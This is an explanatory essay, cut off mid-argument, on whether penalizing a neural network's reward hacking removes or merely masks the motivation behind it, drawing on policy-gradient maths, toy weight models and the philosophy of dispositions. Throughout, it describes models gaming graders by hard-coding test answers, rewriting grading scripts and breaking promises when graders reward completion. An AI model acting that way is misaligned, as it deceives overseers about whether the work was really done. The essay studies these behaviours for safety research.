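# Removing and Suppressing a Learned Motivation in a Neural Network: Is the Distinction Well Defined?

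## What a learned motivation is and what a penalty changes

Removal and suppression are two explanations of why a trained neural network stops a behavior after its developers penalize it. Removal means that the internal state that pushed the network toward the behavior is gone, while suppression means that the state is still there but something else keeps it from producing the behavior. People who work on AI safety care about the difference because a suppressed motivation might affect behavior again in a setting that training didn't cover. But a network's internal states are spread over a huge number of shared parts, so it is not obvious what it would mean for one of them to be gone.

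### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that encode an input, such as the text of a programming task, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The multipliers are called weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the input.

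Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that developers define to be high when the output is bad. An algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

Developers first train a language model this way on ordinary text, with a loss that measures how badly it predicts what comes next. The post describing Anthropic's *persona selection model* compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty is a training signal that makes the choices that preceded it less likely. If a trained network has a motive, it is a by-product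 of many small adjustments to the weights, not something anyone wrote into them. The weights that carry it probably serve other functions too.

### Behavior, capability, representation, motivation

Suppose a model is trained to write code using a flawed grader. The grader runs each program on five fixed inputs, which the model can see, and gives full marks if all five outputs are right. Early in training, the model happens to write a program that lists the five correct outputs without solving the problem, and it gets full marks. After enough such episodes, the model hard-codes its answers whenever it can. Real cases are similar. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model that put an irrelevant string-parsing pattern into its code because a hidden grading script checked for it.

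The behavior is the hard-coding. The capability is the model's ability to write a program that passes these five tests without solving the problem when a user asks outright for one. The representation is a pattern of activations that encodes, in a form later layers can use, the fact that this grader checks only five inputs. The motivation is whatever internal state or computation pushes the model's choices, in suitable situations, toward passing the grader.

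A model can easily have some of these without the others. A model trained to audit graders needs the representation and probably the capability, but it reports the flaw instead of using it. A model with a strong push toward passing graders behaves normally as long as its graders are sound, since the surest way to pass a sound grader is to solve the problem. A weaker model could have the same push and never notice the flaw. And a model with no push toward passing the grader might still hard-code answers because it learned the habit from sloppy code in its training text.

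There is some evidence for each of these layers in large models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic ran a monitor over the activations of its model Claude Opus 4.8. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs of grader awareness even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it, so the representation was present without any visible behavior. When researchers pushed the activations of a later model, Claude Fable 5, away from the grader representation, its behavior changed and earned less reward, so the representation was influencing its choices.

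Højmark and colleagues tested for motivation by changing what a model believed while keeping the task fixed. They took two copies of an o3 snapshot that had received no safety training and trained them on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late snapshot, the copy that expected the grader to reward completion broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The two copies differ far more in what they expect the grader to reward than in what they can do, so the gap is decent evidence about what motivates their choices. The researchers treat the motivation as a fact about a model on a particular kind of input,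 rather than a yes-or-no property of the whole network.

### Two accounts of the push

Shard theory, a research program on how reinforcement forms values in brains and artificial networks, defines a value as a computation that past reinforcement has strengthened, that certain contexts activate, and that steers behavior while it is active. In an example from the overview *Shard Theory*, a baby tastes a red lollipop and the sugar triggers hardwired reinforcement circuitry. The computations that ran just before then become more likely to run again when the baby sees a bright red disk. Small computations like these chain together into larger ones, called shards. In the coding model, a shard might amount to "when test cases are visible, look for the shortest program that matches them", and nothing in it has to be about reward. *Shard Theory* also claims that a shard can respond only to things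 the network represents somewhere and that several shards can share the same feature detectors, both of which matter for removal. It gives the research program poor odds of working out, though the definition can be useful even if the larger theory fails.

On the other account, a motivation is a goal in a sense closer to the everyday one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) follows the researcher Richard Ngo in defining a goal as a set of internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes. The coding model would then represent "the grader gives full marks" as a favored outcome and choose whichever program leads to it, whether or not that program uses hard-coding.

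The accounts disagree about whether a motivation works as a single unit across contexts. If it is a bundle of computations, each tied to particular contexts, a penalty on coding tasks might weaken the coding part and leave a similar part for graded essays unchanged. If it is one favored outcome that all of the network's planning draws on, weakening it in one context should affect behavior in all of them, but blocking only one way of reaching that outcome leaves the other ways available.

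*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the word "motivation" more cautiously. It describes a motivation as something that "votes" for actions it believes will lead to some outcome, but presents this as a model of input-output behavior and makes no claim about any mechanism inside the network that corresponds to a motivation. On that reading, asking whether a motivation is still in the network can only mean asking what the network would do on inputs nobody has tried. Calling a motivation an internal state or computation is a stronger claim, and talk of removing a motivation depends on it.

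We cannot determine which motivation a network has from its behavior in training alone. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training are optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

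### One penalty, step by step

A policy-gradient learner, the common kind in reinforcement learning for language models, gives each available action j a score z_j. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The learner samples an action, receives a signal and shifts the scores. Li (2025) derives the exact shift in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. For a penalty of size one and a learning rate η, the score of the sampled action a falls by η(1 − p_a), and the score of every other action j rises by η·p_j, where p_a and p_j are the actions' probabilities. The rises add up to the size of the fall, because the other actions' probabilities sum to 1 − p_a.

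Suppose the coding model has three options on some task, and treat each whole program as one action. It hard-codes the answers with probability 0.60, solves the problem with probability 0.30, and rewrites the grading script so that everything passes with probability 0.10. It samples hard-coding and gets a penalty. With η = 1, far larger than in practice but easy to follow, the step looks like this:

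| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the answers (penalized) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| Solve the problem | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 |
| Rewrite the grading script | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.12 |

The penalty makes hard-coding less likely and honest work more likely, as the developers intended. But it also makes rewriting the script slightly more likely, even though the same motivation to get full marks could produce both exploits. The update has a term for each action but none for the reason behind it. If rewriting the script had been the second most likely action, with probability 0.30, it would have received the larger increase.

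Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is good for a model. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a rich-get-richer dynamic that takes probability from less likely but valid alternatives until the model's output loses its variety. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, consider it a strength. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on penalties alone. The share of test problems it solved on the first try rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, and the share it solved at least once in 256 tries stayed at 96.9%, so variety survived in that experiment. In both accounts, the probability taken from a penalized choice goes mostly to what the network already favored, so whatever replaces the hard-coding will probably come from the model's existing repertoire.

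A real language model is also more complicated than the table. It makes a choice at every token (a word or piece of a word), and in the setup that Zhu and colleagues use, every token of a wrong answer receives the same −1, so the penalty lowers the scores of the harmless lines in a hard-coded program as well as the offending one. The scores in a network also aren't independent. The formula gives the intended change in scores, but how far they actually move, and which others move with them, depends on how they respond to each weight, which Li notes depends on the architecture. If both exploits depend on the same weights, a penalty on hard-coding may reduce script-rewriting too. A score can also fall either because a push has weakened or because an opposing one has grown.

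Training can change traits that the training signal doesn't target. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. In every run, they rewarded only correctness. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate test set. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The change in an output trait's average level equals the covariance between how strongly an update reweights each output and how much that output shows the trait. For internal features, the change has a second term, because the same output can come with different activations after an update. Soubki and colleagues had to freeze the layers they measured to remove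 this term. So the motive behind an answer could in principle change while the answer stays the same.

How much a penalty changes inside the network is an empirical question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of internal features through training and found that the drift was small, gradual, and mostly in late-layer features related to formatting. The study covers reinforcement learning in general, so it is weak evidence about a penalty on one behavior, but it gives no reason to expect such a penalty to change much of the network.

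### Why the pressure fades

Each penalty gets stronger as the behavior becomes rarer, lowering the score by 0.40η at a probability of 0.60 and by 0.99η at 0.01. But penalties also become less frequent, because they apply only when the behavior occurs. Averaged over all attempts, the downward push is η·p_a(1 − p_a), which is 0.24η at 60%, about 0.01η at 1% and about 0.001η at 0.1%. (Zhu and colleagues have the extra factor p_a inside each update, because they differentiate the probability, whereas Li differentiates its logarithm.) With only two actions, each further tenfold drop in the rate takes roughly ten times as many attempts as the drop before it. The rate never reaches zero, since softmax leaves every action some probability, though developers can see none of the behavior in a finite number of samples.

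Methods that compare answers within a group have the same limit. In the version that Soubki and colleagues simulate, the learner samples eight answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so if all eight rewards are equal, the update is zero. When 1% of answers are hard-coded, about 92% of groups contain no hard-coded answer, and the penalty has no effect on them.

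Zhu and colleagues see an advantage here, because a model that has stopped making a mistake is no longer updated for it, which guards against overfitting. Once hard-coding no longer appears in the samples, the penalty is also the same whether or not the motivation behind it remains. Other updates continue, and they may weaken a computation that is no longer used. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raises only the possibility that propensities a model never exercises in training atrophy. Repairing the grader does not help much either. A model that aims to pass a sound grader and a model that aims to solve the problem write the same programs and earn the same reward, so, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalize the underlying strategy.

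Suppose the developers penalize hard-coding until it stops appearing. Several different networks could produce this result. The motivation to get full marks may have dwindled. It may be as strong as ever but outweighed by a learned aversion to hard-coding. It may also be unchanged while the network now predicts that this grader catches hard-coded answers, so solving the problem is the best way to pass. Or the network may no longer be able to detect that the tests are few. Any of these networks could hard-code zero times in ten thousand attempts. The question is which of them, if any, no longer has the motivation, and by what standard.

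## Masked or lost: dispositions whose suppressor is part of the same system

After a penalty, a network could stop hard-coding because a learned aversion outweighs its push toward full marks, even though that push remains. Whether the network still has the motivation depends partly on a question philosophers have debated since the 1990s. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and an object can have one without showing it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. It is harder to decide whether an object has a disposition when something would stop it from responding even under the right conditions. Most philosophers agree that the object keeps its disposition if the obstacle is outside it, but they disagree if the obstacle is part of the object. A penalty changes only the network's weights, so any suppressor it creates is part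 of the network and falls under this disagreement.

### Why "would break if dropped" is not enough

The simplest account of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.

C is the stimulus, such as a fall, and M is the manifestation, such as breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. If it were correct, the question about the network would be easy to answer, because a network that would not hard-code its answers when it sees the test cases would have no disposition to do so, whatever its weights contained.

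C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined an electro-fink, a device that detects an approaching conductor and makes a dead wire live just in time to conduct. The wire is dead before then, even though it would conduct if a conductor touched it. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead on contact, so the wire is live but would not conduct. A fink is a factor that supplies or removes a disposition just when something would trigger it.

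Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird added the case of a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass would survive a fall because the packing interrupts the process that leads from impact to breaking, but the glass itself is unchanged. Johnston calls something like the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. An object can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe an iron cooking pot with a grenade and a sensitive detonator attached, which breaks when someone strikes it although iron pots aren't fragile. A model that hard-codes its answers purely out of a habit learned from sloppy code is a bit like the pot, since it behaves like a model that wants full marks.

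David Lewis tried to save the conditional by tying it to what the object is like inside. Slightly simplified, the definition that Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, proposed is this:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to M.

B is the causal basis of the disposition. A property is intrinsic if every exact duplicate of the object also has it. The live wire with the reversed electro-fink has free electrons, and current would flow if it kept them, so it counts as live. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and plans to make it unbreakable as soon as anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of the others from its production line, so it is as fragile as they are, and the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.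 An external program that checks a model's code and blocks anything hard-coded plays the same role as the sorcerer, and nobody would say that installing it removed a motivation from the model.

Lewis's definition handles finks better than masks. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the fall and still doesn't break, so the definition seems to imply that it isn't disposed to break. Lewis answers by putting the exception into the stimulus. A poison is a substance that kills if someone swallows it without the antidote, and the glass is disposed to break if it falls without packing. Lewis suspected that this and talk of masks were only different ways of describing the same facts. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an unpacked duplicate of the glass is plainly disposed to break when it falls. If dispositions are intrinsic, the packed glass must have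 the same disposition.

Turyn raises a different objection in *On dispositional masks*. If the laws of nature leave some things to chance, no list of exceptions can guarantee that a disposition will manifest. Language models sample their outputs, so even a complete description of the prompt usually leaves open whether the model will hard-code.

### The case against internal masks

In Handfield and Bird's version of Lewis's story, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself will lose its brittle structure if anyone strikes it. The brittle structure is still there, but they think it plausible that this glass is not fragile.

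In their second example, whether the disposition is present depends on which object we are talking about. A pile of uranium is above critical mass. Boron rods hang over it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile when radiation gets too high. The uranium on its own is disposed to melt down. So is the combination of uranium and raised rods, though finkishly, because the fail-safe would drop the rods in time to prevent a meltdown. The combination of uranium, rods and a working fail-safe is not disposed to melt down.

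Handfield and Bird use two milk drinkers to extend this to masks. Joon's body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so Joon adds the enzyme to milky drinks. Joon is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, which has the same effect in the gut, but it would be silly to call Jim a lactose-intolerant person with an internal antidote.

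Sungho Choi, the most persistent critic of internal finks and masks, proposed two tests that would explain these verdicts. The first is whether the object would respond to the stimulus, and the second is whether some exact duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The packed glass fails the first test but passes the second, because a duplicate without packing is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, because every duplicate of it carries the enchantment. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, adds that when we call something fragile we are talking about its whole internal state, so anything fink-like added inside it changes the basis of the disposition. Handfield presents this as a fact about how we use words like "fragile", not about a physical process in which the enchantment overcomes the fragility.

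Suppose the penalty left intact the weights that raise the score of hard-coding but built up others that lower it by more. Every duplicate of this network contains both groups. On Choi's and Handfield's view, the whole network isn't disposed to hard-code, so if we treat the motivation as a disposition of the whole network, the penalty has removed it. Like the uranium, though, the group that raises the score keeps its own disposition. The rest of the network is an obstacle outside that group, so the penalty has only suppressed the disposition there.

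This answer requires us to say which part we mean. Handfield and Bird meet the same difficulty in a debate about what makes it true that a person is following the rule for addition, given that people forget to carry and can't hold very long numbers in their heads. One suggestion is that some component of the brain follows the rule perfectly and other components interfere, much as a pocket calculator's processor can add numbers that its memory and display can't hold. They reply that we would still need a principled reason to pick out the processor instead of the processor plus the memory. They call this the privileging problem. They also point out that people answer questions, while a component of a brain does something else that contributes to the answer.

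Both points apply more strongly to networks. A group of weights does not write programs, so at most it is disposed to raise a score, which is different from being disposed to hard-code. Unlike uranium and boron rods, which are separate objects, a network's weights usually serve several functions at once, so there may be no natural boundary around the ones that push toward full marks. Handfield and Bird think it plausible that future neuropsychologists will solve this problem for brains. Someone would have to solve it for a network before "the part that still has the motivation" referred to anything definite.

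The denial also applies only to dispositions. Choi describes an object made of a strange material that turns rectangular as soon as anyone starts counting its corners. Until then it is triangular, as Handfield agrees, even though nobody could ever count three corners on it. Unlike fragility, then, a shape can survive an internal fink. A motivation is more like a shape if it is a standing arrangement of weights, in which case an internal suppressor would leave it in place, and more like fragility if it is a tendency to choose certain things. Defining a motivation as an internal state that pushes choices combines the two, so the denial alone can't settle whether a suppressed motivation is still there.

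### The case for internal masks

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, discusses two of the standard examples on the other side, both from Randolph Clarke. In one, a strong man acquires an internal property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. He would never lift the object, yet he seems to be strong until he touches it. The other comes from Clarke's own childhood. In a game of American football when he was eight or nine, he broke free of the defenders with the ball but dropped it before reaching the goal. Clarke holds that he had the power to score, and that his own tendency to drop the ball while running masked that power. Turyn adds drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with abilities the drinker seems to keep.

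Michael Fara and Anthony Everett also accept internal interference. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who believes in finks and masks should accept internal ones, as should anyone who thinks standard dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic. Lewis was even willing to say that a thing with an internal fink is disposed in two opposite ways at once, a consequence he found surprising but unobjectionable. For example, a glass can have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would make it lose the first property when struck.

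On this view, the penalized network still has the motivation, but the penalty has suppressed it, so it is masked. If deleting the suppressing weights brought hard-coding back at once, it would seem natural to say that the tendency was there all along, since the deletion would have added nothing that favors hard-coding. A critic can answer that deleting weights produces a different network, which has a disposition the old one lacked. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them.

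Choi's main objection is that if internal obstacles can mask dispositions, too many things count as having them. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals disposed to rust. It doesn't rust because its first contact with oxygen and moisture produces a dense layer of oxide that protects the rest. If that layer only masks the disposition, then aluminium is disposed to rust. Similarly, a healthy bird has weight, which is enough to make most unsupported things fall, so the bird would be disposed to drop out of the sky, with its ability to fly as the mask. Choi thinks these results are absurd and that Clarke has no principled way to avoid them while keeping the examples of the strong man and the football.

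The same worry applies to networks. Ordinary text contains sloppy code, insults and lies, so for almost any bad output, a model trained on such text has probably learned something that slightly favors it. Other parts of the model usually outweigh these influences. If each influence counts as a masked motivation, every language model is full of them, and saying that a penalty left one behind means very little.

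Fara draws the line by how long the obstacle lasts. Suppose lemons give someone a stomach-ache unless they drink milk first. Fara says the person keeps the disposition to get the stomach-ache after drinking the milk, but would lose it after an operation that permanently improved their digestion. Handfield and Bird are not sure that milk coating a stomach is intrinsic to the person, but they are willing to grant Fara's point because it still implies that a relatively permanent internal obstacle removes a disposition.

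Fara's test gives an odd result for networks. An instruction in the prompt not to hard-code lasts for one conversation, like the milk, while a penalty changes the weights, which is closer to the operation. The instruction would then mask the motivation and the penalty would remove it, even if both lowered the same score by the same amount. Developers also often train a model further after a penalty, so it isn't clear that a suppressor in the weights is permanent enough for its effect to count as removal.

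### Naming the circumstances and the rate

Kittle thinks both sides have been arguing about dispositions they haven't fully specified. He imagines Ally, a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when dropped from about 1.5 meters. In the laboratory, at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, she puts some rods on the "disposed to break" pile. In her kitchen, she would put the same rods on the other pile. Neither sorting is mistaken, and the rods haven't changed. "Disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a property until somebody specifies the circumstances. Kittle calls these the definitional circumstances and treats them as part of what the disposition is, whereas other philosophers add normal conditions only to exclude finks and masks.

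A bird is not disposed to fall when unsupported in ordinary air, though it probably is in a vacuum or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometers. The absurdity in Choi's example comes from reading the dispositions to fall and to fly as covering the same situations.

Dispositions also differ in how reliably they manifest. Something soluble dissolves nearly every time, but a man can count as irascible even if he gets angry only half the time someone provokes him. If a bird must fly in at least 90% of the relevant cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall in those same cases only if falling in 10% or fewer is enough. In the football case, Kittle suggests that a player might count as disposed to score if he succeeds in 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20% of runs. The same boy can have both dispositions in the same games, and when he drops the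 ball, his disposition to drop it masks his disposition to score.

Kittle concludes that we should not ascribe two opposed dispositions to one object if both are highly reliable and their circumstances are the same, or if one set of circumstances falls within the other. On this view, the answer for the coding model depends on the circumstances and the required rate. The figures below are invented and use Kittle's 20% as the threshold for being disposed to hard-code.

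| Circumstances, with test cases visible | Share of tasks | Rate of hard-coding | Disposed to hard-code at a 20% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit in the prompt | 99% | 0.1% | No |
| Prompt warns of a very short time limit | 1% | 35% | Yes |
| Both kinds of task together | 100% | 0.45% | No |

By this standard, the penalty removed, rather than suppressed, the disposition to hard-code on tasks in general, and it left in place a disposition to hard-code under time pressure.

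The example also shows that Kittle's rule is too strict. Suppose the model hard-coded 95% of the time under time pressure. It would then be very reliably disposed to hard-code under time pressure. Because only 1% of tasks involve time pressure, it would still avoid hard-coding about 99% of the time over all tasks, so it would also be very reliably disposed to avoid it. Kittle's rule excludes two strong tendencies like these when one set of circumstances falls within the other, but the combination is not absurd when the smaller set is so rare. Developers have a practical reason to allow it, because a motivation that appears only in rare situations has this form.

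Kittle's approach needs some limit on what counts as a circumstance. Turyn reports that David Manley and Ryan Wasserman object to a similar idea because it implies that, under ideal enough conditions, everything is disposed to do whatever it possibly could. A sheet of paper would break when dropped if conditions were ideal for breaking it, but paper isn't fragile. Similarly, a competent model will probably hard-code when a user asks outright, but that shows only capability. A test for a motivation has to use circumstances that leave the model intact and give it a real choice. An unusual prompt that happens to disable a suppressor changes only the model's surroundings, as a vacuum changes the bird's, but editing the suppressing weights changes the model itself, much as clipping the bird's wings changes the bird.

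Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, argues that Kittle's attempt to separate the two kinds of case fails, and sees no prospect of drawing the distinction. According to Turyn, Choi thinks the boy in the football example just has a probabilistic disposition to score. A fair coin that lands on heads had a 50% disposition to land on tails, and nobody thinks that landing on heads masked it. Turyn agrees about the football but thinks that drunkenness is better explained as interference. Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, still described the debate over internal interference as ongoing.

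The coin example shows that a low rate can have more than one explanation. A model that hard-codes once in a thousand tasks might have a strong push to do so and a suppressor, or just a very weak push. On Turyn's account, a mask can make a manifestation less likely without preventing it, as bubble wrap might reduce a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%. Calling a disposition masked is then partly a claim about how often it would manifest without the mask, and Kittle's circumstances and thresholds do not provide that rate. We can use them to identify which tendencies the network has, but not whether one weak push or two strong opposing ones produced them. Which of these standards should decide what counts as removal is a separate choice.

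### Is a motivation like fragility?

Most of these examples involve glass, metal or uranium, and motivations may be different. *Desires and dispositions* (Ashwell, 2009) gives the example of someone who wants coffee because they love the taste, but also wants to go without it in order to sleep. Suppose that every afternoon the wish to sleep is stronger, and they don't drink any. If we treated this person like the enchanted glass, we would have to say that they have no disposition to drink coffee in the afternoon, and perhaps that they don't want any. That seems wrong, because they do want coffee and are resisting it.

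People try to keep their beliefs consistent, but they often knowingly have conflicting desires. Ashwell takes such conflicts as evidence that one thing can have opposed dispositions. *Conflicts of desire* challenges the common assumption that a person's mental states produce behavioral dispositions only jointly, which would allow desires to conflict but not dispositions. It proposes treating dispositions as basic properties out of which a mind is built. This fits the picture of a network in which one group of weights pushes toward hard-coding and another pushes away from it.

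But the coffee drinker doesn't prove that internal masks exist, because a craving can show in many more ways than fragility can. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, argues that to desire something is just to have a suitable pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. A dieter who never takes a bite of a chocolate cake may still feel an urge to reach for it, look away on purpose and announce that they won't have any. We could say the dieter has two conflicting desires, but Schwitzgebel prefers to say that they have a mixed pattern, so it isn't quite right to say either that they want the cake or that they don't. Choi could accept most of this. The dieter may lack the disposition to eat the cake but have many other dispositions that go with wanting it, which would explain why the case feels so different from the enchanted glass.

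This suggests looking for other effects of the motivation in the network. If a model that no longer hard-codes starts rewriting the grading script to get full marks, its motivation still shows, as the dieter's does. We can say this without assuming that the network feels anything.

The comparison gets weaker if the push has no other effects. Suppose one layer adds a number to the score for hard-coding, a later layer always subtracts it, and the push leaves no other trace. Schwitzgebel thinks a mind's internal architecture matters to desire only insofar as it supports the overall pattern of dispositions, so on his view a number that never affects anything else would not be a desire. The case is less clear if a motivation is an internal state that pushes choices. The number pushes on every such task, in the sense that the model would hard-code more often if the later layer subtracted less.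 The push itself is not masked, because it raises the score every time and the later layer only keeps it from changing what the model writes.

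## Cancelling a drive and shrinking it: two networks with the same behavior

If a later layer always subtracts a network's push toward hard-coding, the network writes the same programs as one that never had the push. A two-weight model is enough to compare these networks and work out which one a penalty tends to produce.

### A drive with two weights

Let the coding model's drive toward hard-coding, on a task with visible test cases, be

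s = w + v·p

The weight w is the push that visible test cases always produce. The context feature p is 1 when the situation has some other feature, such as the prompt format that the developers use in penalty training, and 0 otherwise. The weight v is how much p adds to the drive when it is 1. At s = 0, nothing pushes the model toward hard-coding, and it solves the problem.

Earlier training, in which the context feature never appears, leaves the model with w = 2 and v = 0. The developers then penalize hard-coding, with p = 1 throughout. Many pairs of weights remove the drive during this training, since it disappears whenever w + v = 0. Pure shrinking lowers w to 0 and leaves v at 0, while pure cancelling leaves w at 2 and lowers v to −2. The two networks behave identically on every task in penalty training. When p = 0, the shrunk network still has no drive, but the cancelled network has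 the full original drive.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, produces a third network. Take s²/2 as the loss, which is zero only when the drive is gone. Its slope is s with respect to w and s·p with respect to v, and these are equal because p = 1. Each step therefore lowers both weights by ηs, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the weights go from (2, 0) to (1.8, −0.2), then to (1.64, −0.36). Since w − v stays at 2 and training stops when w + v = 0, the final weights are w = 1 and v = −1. When p = 0, the drive returns at 1, half its original strength.

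This pair is the closest to the starting point of all the pairs that make the drive zero at p = 1. Gradient descent moves the weights about 1.41, while pure shrinking or pure cancelling would move them 2. Gradient descent does not inherently favor shrinking the old push over building an opposing one.

The result gets worse with more context features. If k features are all present throughout penalty training, each has its own weight, and all of these weights fall in step with w. The drive reaches zero when

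w = 2k/(k + 1)

For k = 9, w ends at 1.8 and each of the nine context weights ends at −0.2. The penalty lowers w by only 0.2 because the change is spread across ten weights. Each missing context feature then raises the drive by 0.2, and if all nine are missing, the drive returns to 90% of its original strength.

| | w | v | Drive at p = 1 | Drive at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
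| Pure shrinking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure cancelling | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient descent, one context feature | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent, nine context features | 1.8 | −0.2 each | 0 | 1.8 |

A single strong feature has the same effect as many weak ones. If p is 3 instead of 1 during penalty training, v changes three times as fast as w, and w again ends at 1.8. So how much of the drive remains depends on how strongly the network represents the training context, which is unrelated to the motivation. Many optimizers rescale the step for each weight, and they would divide the change between v and w differently.

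The squared loss stops changing the weights at s = 0, whereas a reinforcement-learning penalty keeps lowering s, more and more slowly, as long as any hard-coding remains. But any loss that depends on the two weights only through their sum leaves w − v fixed. Suppose s is now the score for hard-coding minus the score for honest work, and these are the only options. At s = 2, the model hard-codes 88% of the time. If the penalty brings this down to 0.1% at p = 1, s is about −6.9 and w is about −2.5, so the model would hard-code about 8% of the time at p = 0. With nine context features, it would hard-code 75% of the time at p = 0. A long penalty can therefore reverse the original push toward hard-coding as well as cancel it, but with nine features it has not yet done either when hard-coding at p = 1 has fallen to 0.1%.

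Because the difference is conserved, the network's final weights depend on its history. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* is also about this kind of dependence, in this case how a model's properties at the start of reinforcement learning affect the outcome.

### What turns cancelling into shrinking

More varied penalty training would help. If the context feature is missing from even a few of the penalized tasks, the squared loss is zero on every penalized task only when w = 0 and v = 0. Gradient descent eventually reaches this solution, but slowly. If 1% of the tasks have p = 0, the last part of the drive shrinks roughly 400 times more slowly than the behavior disappears from the other 99%.

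Weight decay has a similar effect without any new tasks. It is commonly added to training and shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the model with one context feature, it pulls w down from 1 and v up from −1 at the same rate. Their sum stays at zero, so the behavior at p = 1 doesn't change, but their difference is no longer conserved. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step removes 0.1% of the difference, so the drive that would return at p = 0 halves about every 700 steps. By comparison, the penalty halves the visible drive about every three steps.

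During this phase the network moves from half-cancelled to almost fully shrunk while its behavior in training stays the same. If removal means that w is gone, then it happens gradually, well after the behavior has stopped, and the developers can't see it in anything the model writes. It also happens only if w isn't useful for anything else in training, because otherwise the loss on that other task will keep w from shrinking away.

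### When no input tells them apart

So far, the network could receive inputs for which p = 0. Suppose instead that p is 1 on every input it could ever receive, perhaps because the feature responds to any text. The shrunk and the cancelled network then compute the same function, and on Choi's tests for dispositions, neither is disposed to hard-code. The networks differ only in how they store a zero. An engineer could add w and v in advance, store the sum, 0, and change no output.

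Further training would not reveal the difference either. If a new reward favored hard-coding, w and v would rise by equal amounts in both networks, so the drive would return at the same speed in both. This is specific to models that only add. In a deep network, where weights multiply each other, the sizes of the weights affect how fast it learns, so two networks that behave identically can respond differently to the same training.

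Damaging the weights makes the two networks behave differently, even in the small model. Suppose every weight gets a random error of about 10%, as might happen if someone stored the weights with low precision. The cancelled network's drive would typically be about 0.28 away from zero, because the errors in 2 and −2 don't cancel, while the shrunk network's drive would stay at zero. So a difference that exists only in the weights can have practical consequences, but only for someone who changes the weights.

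### A want and an equal counter-want

The same problem arises for anyone who infers motives from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the observer already knows an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. They describe the agent as a reward function, which gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

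Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. A coding model that always solves the problem honestly could therefore want full marks by any means, but have a planner that never acts on that desire.

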